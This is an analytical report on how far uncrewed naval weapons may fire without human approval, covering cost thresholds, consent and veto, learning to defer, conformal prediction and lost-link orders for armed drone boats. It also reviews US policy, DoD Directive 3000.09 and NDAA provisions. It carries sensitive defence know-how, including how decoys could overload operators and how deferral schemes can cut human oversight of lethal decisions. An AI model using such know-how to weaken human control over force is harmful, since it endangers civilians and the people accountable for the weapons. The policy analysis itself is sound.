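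The calculation leaves out the option of holding fire briefly and looking again. When the missile is still 25 kilometres away, a five-second delay adds little risk, and the next few radar returns may settle what it is. A system should therefore have a high threshold for firing early without asking, and it should ask the operator early, while there is still time for a considered answer. If it waits until its classification is nearly certain, the operator's answer may be of little use.

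### What should happen if nobody answers

If no answer comes, the system follows the default its designers chose, and the expected loss from that default depends heavily on the contact. At *p* = 0.95, the expected loss is 23.75 for holding and 5 for firing. At *p* = 0.5, it is 12.5 for holding and 50 for firing, so no single default suits both cases.

Without an answer, the system is back to choosing between firing and holding, so the original cut-off of 0.80 applies again. It divides the band into a part where silence should mean hold and a part where silence should mean fire. With *c* at 2, the full rule is:

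| Probability that the contact is hostile | What the system does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Holds without asking | |
| 0.25 to 0.80 | Asks for consent | Holds |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Warns that it will fire, and allows a veto | Fires |
| Above 0.95 | Fires without asking | |

Consent and veto can therefore both be right on the same ship in the same minute. In Douer and Meyer's model, the operator always decides, so choosing between consent and veto doesn't change the result, but the choice starts to matter when operators fail to respond.

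Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and the operator answers only half the time. Asking under consent has an expected loss of 14.6, compared with 10 for firing straight away and 8.4 for asking under veto. An operator who often fails to answer can therefore still be worth consulting, provided that the default is the better guess. These figures assume that operators judge equally well under both arrangements, which the experiments on human reliance give reason to doubt.

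Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of default matters. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) simulated a robot that had to steer left, right or straight through a passage and could fall back on a preset action when its software was unsure. Collisions and total cost both rose substantially when that action was driving straight on instead of waiting safely. The robot could always wait safely, but a ship under attack may be hit while it waits, so "hold" isn't necessarily the cautious default.

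A navy might still want the weapon to hold fire whenever nobody answers. That would be sensible if it doubts that the software's probabilities are accurate, or if it thinks a machine should never kill because somebody was distracted. In the invented example, that policy adds 18.75 to the expected loss from each unanswered contact when *p* = 0.95.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of a band between two cut-offs is much older than modern AI and comes from character recognition, where machines reading printed text needed a rule for which characters to pass to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule, which is to reject a case whenever the machine's most probable answer isn't probable enough. It also showed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more cases.

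For a choice between two labels, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule as a probability band from *c* to 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for rejecting a case and any error has a penalty of 1. If *c* is 0.2, the machine refers a case to a human when the probability of either label is between 0.2 and 0.8. The naval calculation gives the same band if a wrong engagement and a missed threat both have a penalty of 1 and the human never errs. Chow's rule therefore doesn't account for unequal penalties or operator error, both of which matter on a warship.

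In **learning to defer**, developers train two components together. One labels the input, and the other estimates how likely the human operator is to label it correctly. The system passes the case to the operator if that probability is at least as high as the software's confidence in its best label. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the method from a 1957 paper by Chow to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

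Learning to defer can produce different decisions at the same level of confidence. An operator might be good at recognising fishing boats on camera but poor at judging fast, low contacts on radar. If the software is 70% sure about one contact of each kind, Chow's rule treats them alike, while learning to defer sends the operator only the one on camera. The standard version of learning to defer counts every mistake equally, so a navy would still have to add its own *W* and *M*.

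Most such systems also assume that the human is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, where the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent record and defers to the expert less as they tire. On chest X-rays, it raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to 0.836. The experts were simulated, and the researchers exaggerated their fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so we can infer little from the size of the gain about real hospitals, and even less about ships.

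Applied to weapons, this principle can lead the system to fire without asking because its operator is tired. Suppose that fatigue doubles the operator's miss rate to 20% and triples the rate of wrong approvals to 15%. With *c* at 2, the band in which the system asks shrinks from 0.25–0.95 to 0.49–0.92. It would now fire on a contact rated 0.93 without asking, though it would have consulted a fresh operator. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that handing cases to the software when people tire can reduce oversight if the software errs. A captain would probably do better to relieve the tired operator.

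Learning to defer also faces practical obstacles, because the software can learn about the operator only from cases it has passed on, and only if somebody later establishes the truth. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes training examples that record both the correct answer and what each expert said. Its analysis doesn't cover experts whose behaviour changes or who are sometimes unavailable. Warships rarely fire in combat, so most examples would have to come from simulators, where operators know nobody will die. For now, learning to defer is more useful to navies as a reason to measure their operators' error rates than as a method for controlling weapons.

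### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single probability with a list of labels that remain plausible. A navy could apply it to radar contacts in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerable error rate, such as 10%.
2. Run the software on contacts of known identity that played no part in its training, and record the probability it gave to the true label each time.
3. Find the cut-off that would have kept the true label for at least 90% of them.
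4. For each new contact, keep every label whose probability reaches that cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. A contact rated 0.90 missile and 0.10 aircraft keeps only the "missile" label, while one rated 0.65 and 0.35 keeps both. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the software acts by itself when one label remains and otherwise picks a suitable human expert. Singh and colleagues also send the case to a human when no label reaches the cut-off, since the input may be unlike anything in the calibration data.

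One advantage of this method over the simple cost rule is that its guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate, provided that future contacts resemble the ones in step 2. Its weakness is that the guarantee is an average across all contacts, so if 10 contacts in 1,000 are missiles, the software can meet a 90% target while getting all 10 wrong.

Singh and colleagues found this failure when they tested seven kinds of model on 15 sets of civilian data, including credit records, medical data and sensor readings from trucks. With a 90% target, the ordinary method kept the true label for only 30.5% of the rare cases on average, and for fewer than 1% of truck failures with some models. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised the average to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of all cases needing human review from 12.5% to 38.3%. That would be a heavy load for an operator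 with seconds per contact.

Separate cut-offs still don't make the method safe for firing. The other 990 contacts are harmless, and a 90% guarantee for harmless contacts allows the software to drop the label "harmless" from 99 of them. Some or all of those 99 could be left with only the label "missile". A ship that fired whenever "missile" was the only label left might then shoot at far more harmless contacts than missiles.

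A navy would need a much stricter error rate for harmless contacts, perhaps one in 10,000, which requires about 10,000 known harmless contacts for calibration. Ordinary peacetime traffic could supply those. Real attacks by current missiles are much rarer, so the guarantee for missiles would depend on simulations or old recordings. Choosing a different error rate for each class also reintroduces *W* and *M* indirectly, because somebody must decide how many missed missiles are as bad as one wrong engagement.

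### When the stated confidence is wrong

Every version of the cost rule relies on *p*. Software is well calibrated if, among the contacts it rates at 0.9, about nine in ten are hostile. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also finds that the rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

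Overconfidence does the most damage when the system doesn't ask a human. If the software gives each contact in a group a 0.96 probability of being hostile, but only 70% of them are, the system fires on all of them without asking, and the average loss is 30. Asking would have reduced the average loss to 5.25.

Good software can also miscalculate *p* when a ship moves to waters where hostile contacts are more or less common. If a missile is 36 times as likely as a harmless aircraft to produce a given radar reading, *p* is 0.80 where one in ten contacts is hostile, but less than 0.04 where one in a thousand is. Software tuned for a war zone could therefore be badly wrong about the same reading in a peaceful strait.

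Gaus and colleagues tested how well software's uncertainty works as a trigger for handing over control, using recordings of everyday human activities rather than military data. On first-person video, the software was wrong 36.5% of the time overall and 19.9% on the tenth of cases where it was most confident. The choice of threshold mattered far more than the technique for measuring uncertainty, since seven techniques produced nearly the same decisions. The uncertainty scores still distinguished likely errors from likely successes when the researchers removed half the video frames.

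They did not work for activities missing from the training data. The software's confidence averaged 74% on these activities, compared with 66% on familiar ones, probably because a new activity shares features with a known one and the software confidently picks the nearest match. By analogy, a confidence threshold might work for a patchy radar track but fail on a new type of drone that flies like a light aircraft. The system would give no warning of this failure, because it asks a human only when its confidence is low.

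An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) warn in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that adversaries who study a classifier can flood it with false alarms while making real threats harder to detect. An enemy who knew the band could also send decoys that score around 0.5 to overload the operator with questions.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that it is enough to know which side of a cut-off the true value lies on, so the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If the cut-off is 0.80, confusing 0.88 with 0.96 doesn't change the decision. This helps with small errors, but not with a new drone that the software rates at 0.05.

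Gaus and colleagues recommend a cautious fallback, or a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, when novelty is likely. That is reasonable for robots that can stop. Feldman and colleagues, however, say a weapon system must signal low confidence but "cannot simply freeze". If a ship held fire whenever a contact looked unfamiliar, enemies would learn to make themselves look unfamiliar. A better system would use confidence to restrict firing but never to authorise it alone. It would fire without asking a human only if the contact also met fixed conditions on speed, height, course and location, as in an Aegis doctrine statement. These conditions can fail too, but a captain can read them and test them against local traffic.

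### Can lives go on a common scale?

Another objection is that *W* and *M* stand for deaths, and that nobody can honestly measure an airliner's passengers and a destroyer's crew on one scale. Officers sometimes talk this way. When asked about firing missiles that cost up to $4 million at drones worth perhaps $10,000, Smith replied, "I don't think you can put a price tag on safety" (CBS News, *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*). He was talking about money, but the same reluctance applies to trading one group of lives against another.

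Any threshold for firing implies a ratio of how bad a wrong engagement is to how bad a missed threat is, even if nobody writes it down. A captain who wants to be 95% sure before firing is acting as if a wrong engagement were 19 times as bad. At 99%, the ratio is 99. Leaving the ratio unstated makes it harder for others to challenge.

The values of *W* and *M* also don't have to be precise. If officers agree that *W* is 100 but disagree about whether *M* is 10 or 50, the cut-off lies between 0.67 and 0.91. They can still agree to fire at 0.97 and to hold fire at 0.4. Their disagreement affects only the contacts between 0.67 and 0.91, which are good candidates to refer to a human.

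Military researchers have also tried to avoid putting a number on the harm from each kind of mistake. Laine's 2005 dissertation for the US Air Force's graduate school, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, searched for the best settings for target-recognition software without such numbers. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) explains that the harm from confusing hostile and friendly targets is great but difficult to quantify. Decision-makers instead set limits, and the framework finds the system that performs best within them. A navy might require, for example, that the software wrongly label no more than one friendly contact in 10,000 and leave no more than a fifth of contacts undecided.

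Officers will probably find such limits easier to state and check than costs. But tightening the limit on wrong engagements still eventually means missing more threats or asking a human more often. Laine found that performance depended on both the acceptable error rates and the largest share of contacts that the software could leave undecided. It also matters whose values go into the limits. Douer and Meyer note that a weapon's designers and operators may value outcomes differently, in which case the software and the human will apply different thresholds to the same contact.

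### Engagements that the law forbids

The cost rule permits any engagement if *p* is high enough, but the law does not. It protects some ships, such as hospital ships, and it can forbid an attack on a target that is certainly hostile if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Setting *W* very high is a poor way to represent a prohibition, because a sufficiently large *M* will always outweigh it.

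The usual solution is for the system to rule out every engagement that breaks a fixed prohibition, then choose among the remaining actions by calculating the negative consequences of each. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a version in which either the human or the machine can block an attack on a protected object. Protection fails only if both misidentify the object as unprotected.

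Suppose that the human and the machine each fail to recognise a protected ship 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. If both rely on the same faulty identification, the figure could be as high as 10%. The double check also makes the warship hold fire on more lawful targets. If each mistakes 10% of lawful targets for protected ones, and these errors are also independent, the warship will hold fire against 19% of them. A captain might not be able to accept that in a saturation attack, which is a reason to apply the check mainly to contacts that could have people aboard.

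This works for protections that software can recognise, such as a listed hull, a marked vessel or a closed area, but not for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of autonomous weapons and reports that attempts to turn rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software have mostly failed. The review found no practical method for reproducing the judgments that proportionality requires. A human has to make those judgments, either when the system asks or beforehand, by confining the weapon to places and targets where the question is unlikely to arise.

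## Setting limits in advance for uncrewed vessels out of contact

The officer supervising an armed USV may be on a destroyer 200 kilometres away. With antennas 20 and 10 metres above the water, direct radio contact ends at about 31 kilometres, so messages must be relayed by satellite or aircraft. If that relay fails, the USV has only the orders loaded beforehand.

### Why a live veto fails

An enemy can jam the link between the operator and the vessel by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Under veto, the vessel fires unless the operator objects, and its software can't distinguish an operator who agrees with an attack from one who can't get through to stop it. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by making the weapons lock unless a regular signal arrives from the operator, but then the enemy can disarm the vessel by jamming the link.

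Delay is a less obvious problem. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes only about a quarter of a second each way, but encryption, congested networks and video processing add to that. If a vessel gives its operator 8 seconds to object and messages take 5 seconds each way, even an instant objection would arrive 2 seconds after the shot.

The commander may also shut the link down on purpose, because an enemy can locate a vessel from its transmissions. A vessel that is not transmitting can still receive messages, so if a ceasefire began, the commander could broadcast an order to stop all attacks. But the operator would not know what the vessel was about to attack, and so would have no basis for vetoing a particular shot.

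Losing the link affects navigation and weapons use differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes the Ocius Bluebottle, a surveillance USV that crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote operation when it needs human help to avoid a collision. Such a vessel needs a navigation fallback for when the link is lost, even if it carries no weapons. The paper also notes that unarmed underwater vehicles could damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters.

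### Limits on place, time, target and number

An **area limit** keeps the vessel's weapons away from places such as shipping lanes and ports. It works best as two boundaries, a large one within which the vessel may sail and a smaller one within which it may fire. The smaller boundary must also apply to the target and the missile's path, since a missile can fly far outside its launch area.

The limit fails if the vessel miscalculates its position. If the vessel loses satellite signals and its backup navigation drifts by 1 kilometre an hour, it could be 6 kilometres out of place after six hours. The commander should leave at least 6 kilometres between the firing area and the nearest shipping lane.

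A **time limit** makes the authority to fire expire, which stops the vessel from acting on an old assessment of the situation. It also limits how many harmless ships the vessel will meet while it is allowed to fire. Suppose two civilian ships an hour pass through the firing area, and the software would mistake one in a thousand for a target. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 1.2% over six hours but 9.2% over two days. But authority can expire just as the enemy arrives, and an enemy who learns the schedule can wait until it does.

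A **target limit** names what the vessel may attack, such as one type of missile boat. This is safer than letting the software attack anything it rates as hostile, but it fails when a civilian vessel resembles the permitted type. It can also fail when the software identifies the type correctly, because the type doesn't show which country a target belongs to or whether its crew is trying to surrender. Russia, China, India, Iran, Vietnam and Algeria all have Kilo-class submarines, for example.

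A **limit on engagements** restricts how many times a vessel can repeat a mistake. Without one, a vessel whose software confuses trawlers with missile boats might fire at every trawler it met. A commander who only partly trusts the software can limit each vessel to two attacks, but this doesn't limit casualties, because one of the two targets could be a ferry. Decoys can use up the allowance, and a fleet of 20 vessels with a limit of two each could still make 40 attacks.

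The vessel should fire only if a contact satisfies every limit, so that one faulty reading will usually make it hold fire. This protection is weaker if the limits share a sensor. For instance, satellite navigation supplies both position and time, so an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could defeat both the area and time limits.

### What the vessel does when the link drops

The commander also has to choose what happens when contact is lost. The four basic orders are:

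| Order | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A wrong engagement that nobody can stop | The vessel misses threats, and an enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Withdraw | An armed vessel lingering in a dangerous place without supervision | An enemy can drive the vessel away by jamming, then ambush it on a predictable route home |
| Continue | An enemy ending the mission by jamming | The vessel may attack on orders that no longer fit the situation |
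| Disable itself | An enemy capturing working weapons or software | A radio fault costs the navy a good vessel, and the drifting hull endangers other ships |

"Hold fire" concerns the weapons and "withdraw" concerns navigation, so a vessel can do both. "Continue" is dangerously vague unless the order specifies whether to continue patrolling or attacking. A sensible combination might be to hold fire at once, keep patrolling for half an hour in case the link returns, and then withdraw.

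Holding fire risks no lives aboard a USV, but it may lead to deaths on a crewed ship that the USV is there to protect. In that case, the commander might let the USV shoot at incoming missiles while it is out of contact but forbid it to attack ships.

The orders should also cover what the vessel does when contact returns. It needs to authenticate the signal, because an enemy might impersonate the operator. It should then report what happened and wait for a person to renew its authority to attack, since the operator may not know what it did while out of contact.

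### One patrol, hour by hour

In this invented wartime patrol, an uncrewed surface vessel carries anti-ship missiles and a gun for shooting down incoming missiles. Its commander permits at most two attacks, only on one type of enemy missile boat, inside an area of 40 by 60 kilometres, between 06:00 and 12:00. The operator must consent to each attack. If the link to the operator is down for two minutes, the vessel must not fire its anti-ship missiles, and if the link stays down for another 30 minutes, it must withdraw. The gun may fire automatically throughout.

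| Time | Event | Human decision at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The commander reviews the expected traffic and sets the limits | **Yes, by the commander** |
| 05:30 | The operator checks that the vessel has loaded the right limits and arms it | **Yes, by the operator** |
| 07:10 | The vessel turns to avoid a trawler | No; this is navigation |
| 08:40 | The software identifies a missile boat; the operator studies the camera image and approves an attack | **Yes, by the operator** |
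| 09:15 | The link fails | No |
| 09:17 | The vessel locks its anti-ship missiles | No; it follows the 02:00 orders |
| 09:25 | A second missile boat appears, and the vessel holds fire | No; it follows the 02:00 orders |
| 09:31 | A missile approaches, and the gun shoots it down | No; it follows the 02:00 orders |
| 09:47 | The vessel starts for its recovery point | No; it follows the 02:00 orders |
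| 11:20 | The link returns, and the vessel sends its log | No |
| 11:30 | The commander reads the log and keeps the missiles locked | **Yes, by the commander** |
| 15:00 | A crew recovers the vessel and makes its weapons safe | **Yes, by the recovery crew** |

People made five decisions, but none during the two hours and five minutes without a link, when the vessel used force by firing its gun. A human was on the loop while the link worked and out of the loop afterwards, although the vessel's software did not change.

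If the orders had been to continue attacking, the vessel would have fired on the second missile boat based on a decision made more than seven hours earlier. Suppose this boat had come to pick up survivors from the first. An operator with a camera image might have noticed people in the water and held fire, but the target limit would still have allowed the attack.

### Command without constant control

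Some researchers argue that a person can be properly responsible for such a patrol without supervising it minute to minute. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose the title concept as a replacement for "meaningful human control", the phrase used in much of the debate about autonomous weapons. They think "control" assumes a fairly simple machine and an operator who micromanages it.

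Their model is *mission command*, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. For a USV, the purpose might be to stop missile boats from leaving a strait, and the constraints would be the limits described above.

The comparison is helpful but overstates what the machine can do. Mission command relies on subordinates who understand why they have their orders and can therefore recognise when following them would defeat the purpose. A lieutenant who saw the second missile boat rescuing survivors could reconsider, but the USV could do so only if somebody had written a rule for it. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge the difficulty, rating several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines. They also list monitoring the situation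 among the commander's functions, which a commander cannot do when the link is broken.

Devitt proposes an **advance control directive**, an idea borrowed from the advance care directives in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later can't decide for themselves. Commanders would set out in advance what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay attentive.

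The planning matters as much as the directive. Devitt wants the people who authorise a system to work with it in simulations, exercises and trials until they know how it behaves. Simulators would slow fast engagements so that people could examine each step, and speed up long patrols so that they could watch weeks of behaviour in one sitting. A commander preparing the patrol above might simulate it hundreds of times and stop each run at the moment the vessel would fire. After an accident, investigators could also compare the vessel's actions with the directive.

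An important gap in the medical analogy is that patients mostly accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive can kill people who never agreed to it. Devitt offers a method for writing directives but doesn't specify the legal or operational limits they should contain.

#### Can old orders fit new circumstances?

The main objection is that nobody can foresee everything that might happen after the vessel leaves. Devitt contrasts the proposal with the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants humans to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. The ICRC argues that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to anticipate and limit.

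On the invented patrol, a merchant ship at 15 knots would cross the 60-kilometre side of the firing area in a little over two hours. The commander who studied the traffic at 02:00 could have known what kinds of ship usually pass through, but not which ones would be there at 09:25. A ceasefire, a diverted convoy or a rescue could also have changed the right action.

Supporters can reply that the commander doesn't have to predict every event, only to let the vessel fire solely in situations where its old orders are likely to remain sound. This works for changes that sensors can detect. For example, a limit on nearby traffic could lock the missiles if a fishing fleet enters the area.

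The reply is much weaker when the relevant facts don't change what the sensors detect. A warship looks the same on radar before and after a ceasefire. A broadcast recall would solve that case if the vessel could still receive it, but it wouldn't solve the case of the survivors, because nobody ashore would know about them. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the legal and ethical concerns.

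The objection seems decisive against letting a USV attack ships for days in busy waters without a communications link. It is much weaker against letting a gun shoot at incoming missiles over empty sea for half an hour, because the circumstances are unlikely to change much in that time.

### Mines and torpedoes

Navies have long released weapons that they couldn't call back. A moored mine can have versions of all four limits. Its cable keeps it in one area, a timer can limit how long it stays active, its sensors may respond only to certain magnetic or acoustic signatures, and it can explode only once. A simple contact mine, however, has no target limit and will explode against a ferry as readily as against a destroyer.

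The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. These are in effect lost-link rules, and they all require the weapon to disable itself.

Such limits have not always worked. In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Turkish navy divers had to neutralise a mine that had drifted to the approaches of the Bosphorus. In October 1944, a torpedo fired by the American submarine *Tang* circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. That torpedo ran on a preset course and had no homing device, so the danger came from its steering rather than its choice of target.

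A homing torpedo is a better precedent than a mine for letting a machine complete an attack. The crew chooses a target or a small search area, the torpedo's sonar takes over near the end, and its fuel runs out within minutes. A mine is more like a USV on patrol, because it waits for a target nobody has seen yet. The US Navy's Cold War Captor mine combined the two by listening for a submarine and then releasing a homing torpedo at it.

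Navies and lawyers have accepted the use of these weapons without later human control, but that doesn't mean they should also accept it for an armed USV, which can move, carry several weapons and remain active for weeks. The record of mines is a reason to insist on strict limits, since mines have had the least human control after release and have also been the hardest to make safe.

### What navies do now

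On 14 October 2026, the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a USV had deployed with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group, the aircraft carrier and its escorts. Vincent calls this a historic first (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026). The Navy confirmed that the vessel was midsize (The Maritime Executive, *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, 2026). Reports suggest that it is a Seahawk, built by the American company Leidos (Kantor, *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship*, 2026).

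*Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published by Shephard, reports that the Navy has not disclosed the vessel's identity or payload, so outsiders can't tell whether it carries weapons or what its orders are if the link fails. Cao did say, "Imagine having more guns out there." The article also raises the question of what happens to uncrewed vessels if the ship controlling them sinks. A lost-link order covers the first hours, but after that someone else must have the authority, the equipment and enough knowledge of the mission to take over.

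In September 2026 the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium USVs at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). The Pentagon also asked companies for drone boats that can launch attack drones and be ready for testing within 120 days (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon puts out call for robot boats that launch attack drones*). Such a boat could lose its link to its operator or to any of its drones.

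The publicly known failures so far have been in navigation and basic control. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. In a test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

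Both accidents matter for pre-set limits because a vessel with unreliable steering may not stay inside its firing area or reach its recovery point. Neither involved autonomous engagement, so they aren't direct evidence of how well a USV would identify a target. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law* describes a clause in a draft of the previous year's defence bill that would have made contracts for medium and large USVs conditional on a demonstration of at least 720 hours, or 30 days. Such a demonstration would test endurance rather than target identification.

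Ukraine has far more combat experience with naval drones, but much of it is with remotely controlled boats. Operators steer Magura and Sea Baby boats by video over satellite links and choose what to attack. Ukrainian military intelligence says that missile-armed Maguras shot down Russian helicopters in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. The missiles home in on their targets after launch, much like a torpedo, so these attacks don't show that a boat can safely choose targets on its own.

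The links have sometimes failed without jamming. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes Ukrainian explosive drones that lost their Starlink satellite connection on the way to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea and washed ashore. Starlink had no coverage there, and Musk refused to extend it. Drones that lose contact can be captured, and the Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the newest Sea Baby had several self-destruct systems to prevent this.

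Crossing the Black Sea is also much easier than crossing an ocean. Responding to Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, told an audience in Venice to try it across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, according to Shephard. On a longer journey, a vessel is likely to spend more time relying on old orders.

### The House provision on operating without a link

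A provision of the US defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require Navy and Marine Corps USVs in general, including planned ones, to be able to operate out of contact. Its wording is the same in section 219 of the May 2026 draft (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) and section 222 of the version the committee reported in June (Bill Sponsor, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

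Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Navy secretary would have to take the actions needed to ensure that USVs can operate autonomously when communications fail, and when positioning and timing signals do. Within 270 days, the secretary would have to brief Congress on how well the vessels can:

- carry out "preauthorized mission tasks without continuous human control"
- keep to defined behaviours, decision logic and safety constraints
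- adapt, recover, change task or end the mission within parameters set beforehand.

This provision closely matches the idea of fixing limits before departure, but it never mentions weapons, targets or engagements. A vessel that could do nothing but navigate home safely might satisfy much of it. It also doesn't specify whether an attack can be a "preauthorized mission task", so Directive 3000.09 would still govern the use of weapons.

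Another, more explicit section of the June bill calls for the Air Force to plan experiments with autonomous aircraft for the A-10 attack plane's missions, under "meaningful human command and control" by a qualified military aviator. This control covers target engagement, weapons release and aborting the mission. The phrase resembles the one Hepworth and colleagues use, but here it seems to require a person to be involved in the attack itself.

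The USV provision requires only action and a briefing, although Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) describes it as requiring the Navy to certify that its boats can operate without communications. Another provision in the May draft, section 1015, does include a certification requirement. It would stop the Navy from accepting a USV until its leaders had developed concepts for using it in at least one combat function, such as maritime strike or surveillance.

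The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The final House text of 8 December, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists the USV provision as section 226, under the same title, although negotiators may have changed its wording since June. The bill was not yet law. Smith (2026) wrote that evening in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, but that the House and Senate appeared to be on different paths, with the Senate wanting to combine it with other legislation.

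## Who may set the threshold, and who answers for the result

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", set a minimum probability or response time, or include a general rule that a person must approve each attack.

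Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further human intervention and explains how to get them approved. The official may have meant only that a person always authorises the system's use.

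The directive sets no numerical threshold. It comes closest when it instructs the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but those would measure how well a weapon performs, not when it must involve a human. The glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing. In the terms of the earlier calculation, missed threats (*M*) count under the policy as well as wrong engagements (*W*), but it leaves others to set the ratio between them.

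### Testing, senior review and the exceptions

The directive is more specific about what must happen before a weapon enters service. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The console must show operators clearly which actions they have to perform and which the system will handle. Developers must show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it starts to misbehave.

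Autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, must approve a weapon before formal development. The second round comes before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, missions, operating environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Moving a USV from the open Pacific to a crowded strait could require one, even if its software stayed the same.

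Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or saturation attacks by firing at *materiel* (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also by firing at materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic attacks.

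Phalanx fits the second group. The third group, which covers guns on USVs, is worded slightly more loosely because it doesn't mention sudden or saturation attacks, but it covers only weapons whose operator can intervene. On the invented patrol in the previous section, the gun shot down a missile while the link was broken, so nobody could have stopped it. If a navy plans to let a gun fire in those conditions, the exemption doesn't seem to apply, and the gun should go through senior review.

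The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality, so those appear to remain in force.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers interpret "appropriate". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the procedure without imposing major new limits.

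### Who makes which choice

By the time a captain chooses a mode, other people have settled much of the threshold.

| Who | What they decide | Can the ship's captain change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and the Navy offices that direct them | Which modes exist, what the operator sees, how long a veto lasts | No |
| Senior Pentagon officials | Whether the weapon may enter service, and for which targets and conditions | No |
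| Combatant commanders (who lead US forces in a region) and the fleet | Rules of engagement, and whether the weapon's use stays within its approval | No, but the captain can ask |
| The ship's captain | Which approved modes and doctrine statements are active, and who may activate them | Yes |
| The operator | Whether to approve or stop a particular attack | Yes, by giving the operator narrower orders |

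A captain can generally set a stricter threshold than the approval requires, but not a looser one. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that weapons exempt from review are used only as the exemption allows. For example, a gun exempted because it only shoots down missiles can't be set to attack patrol boats automatically without new approval.

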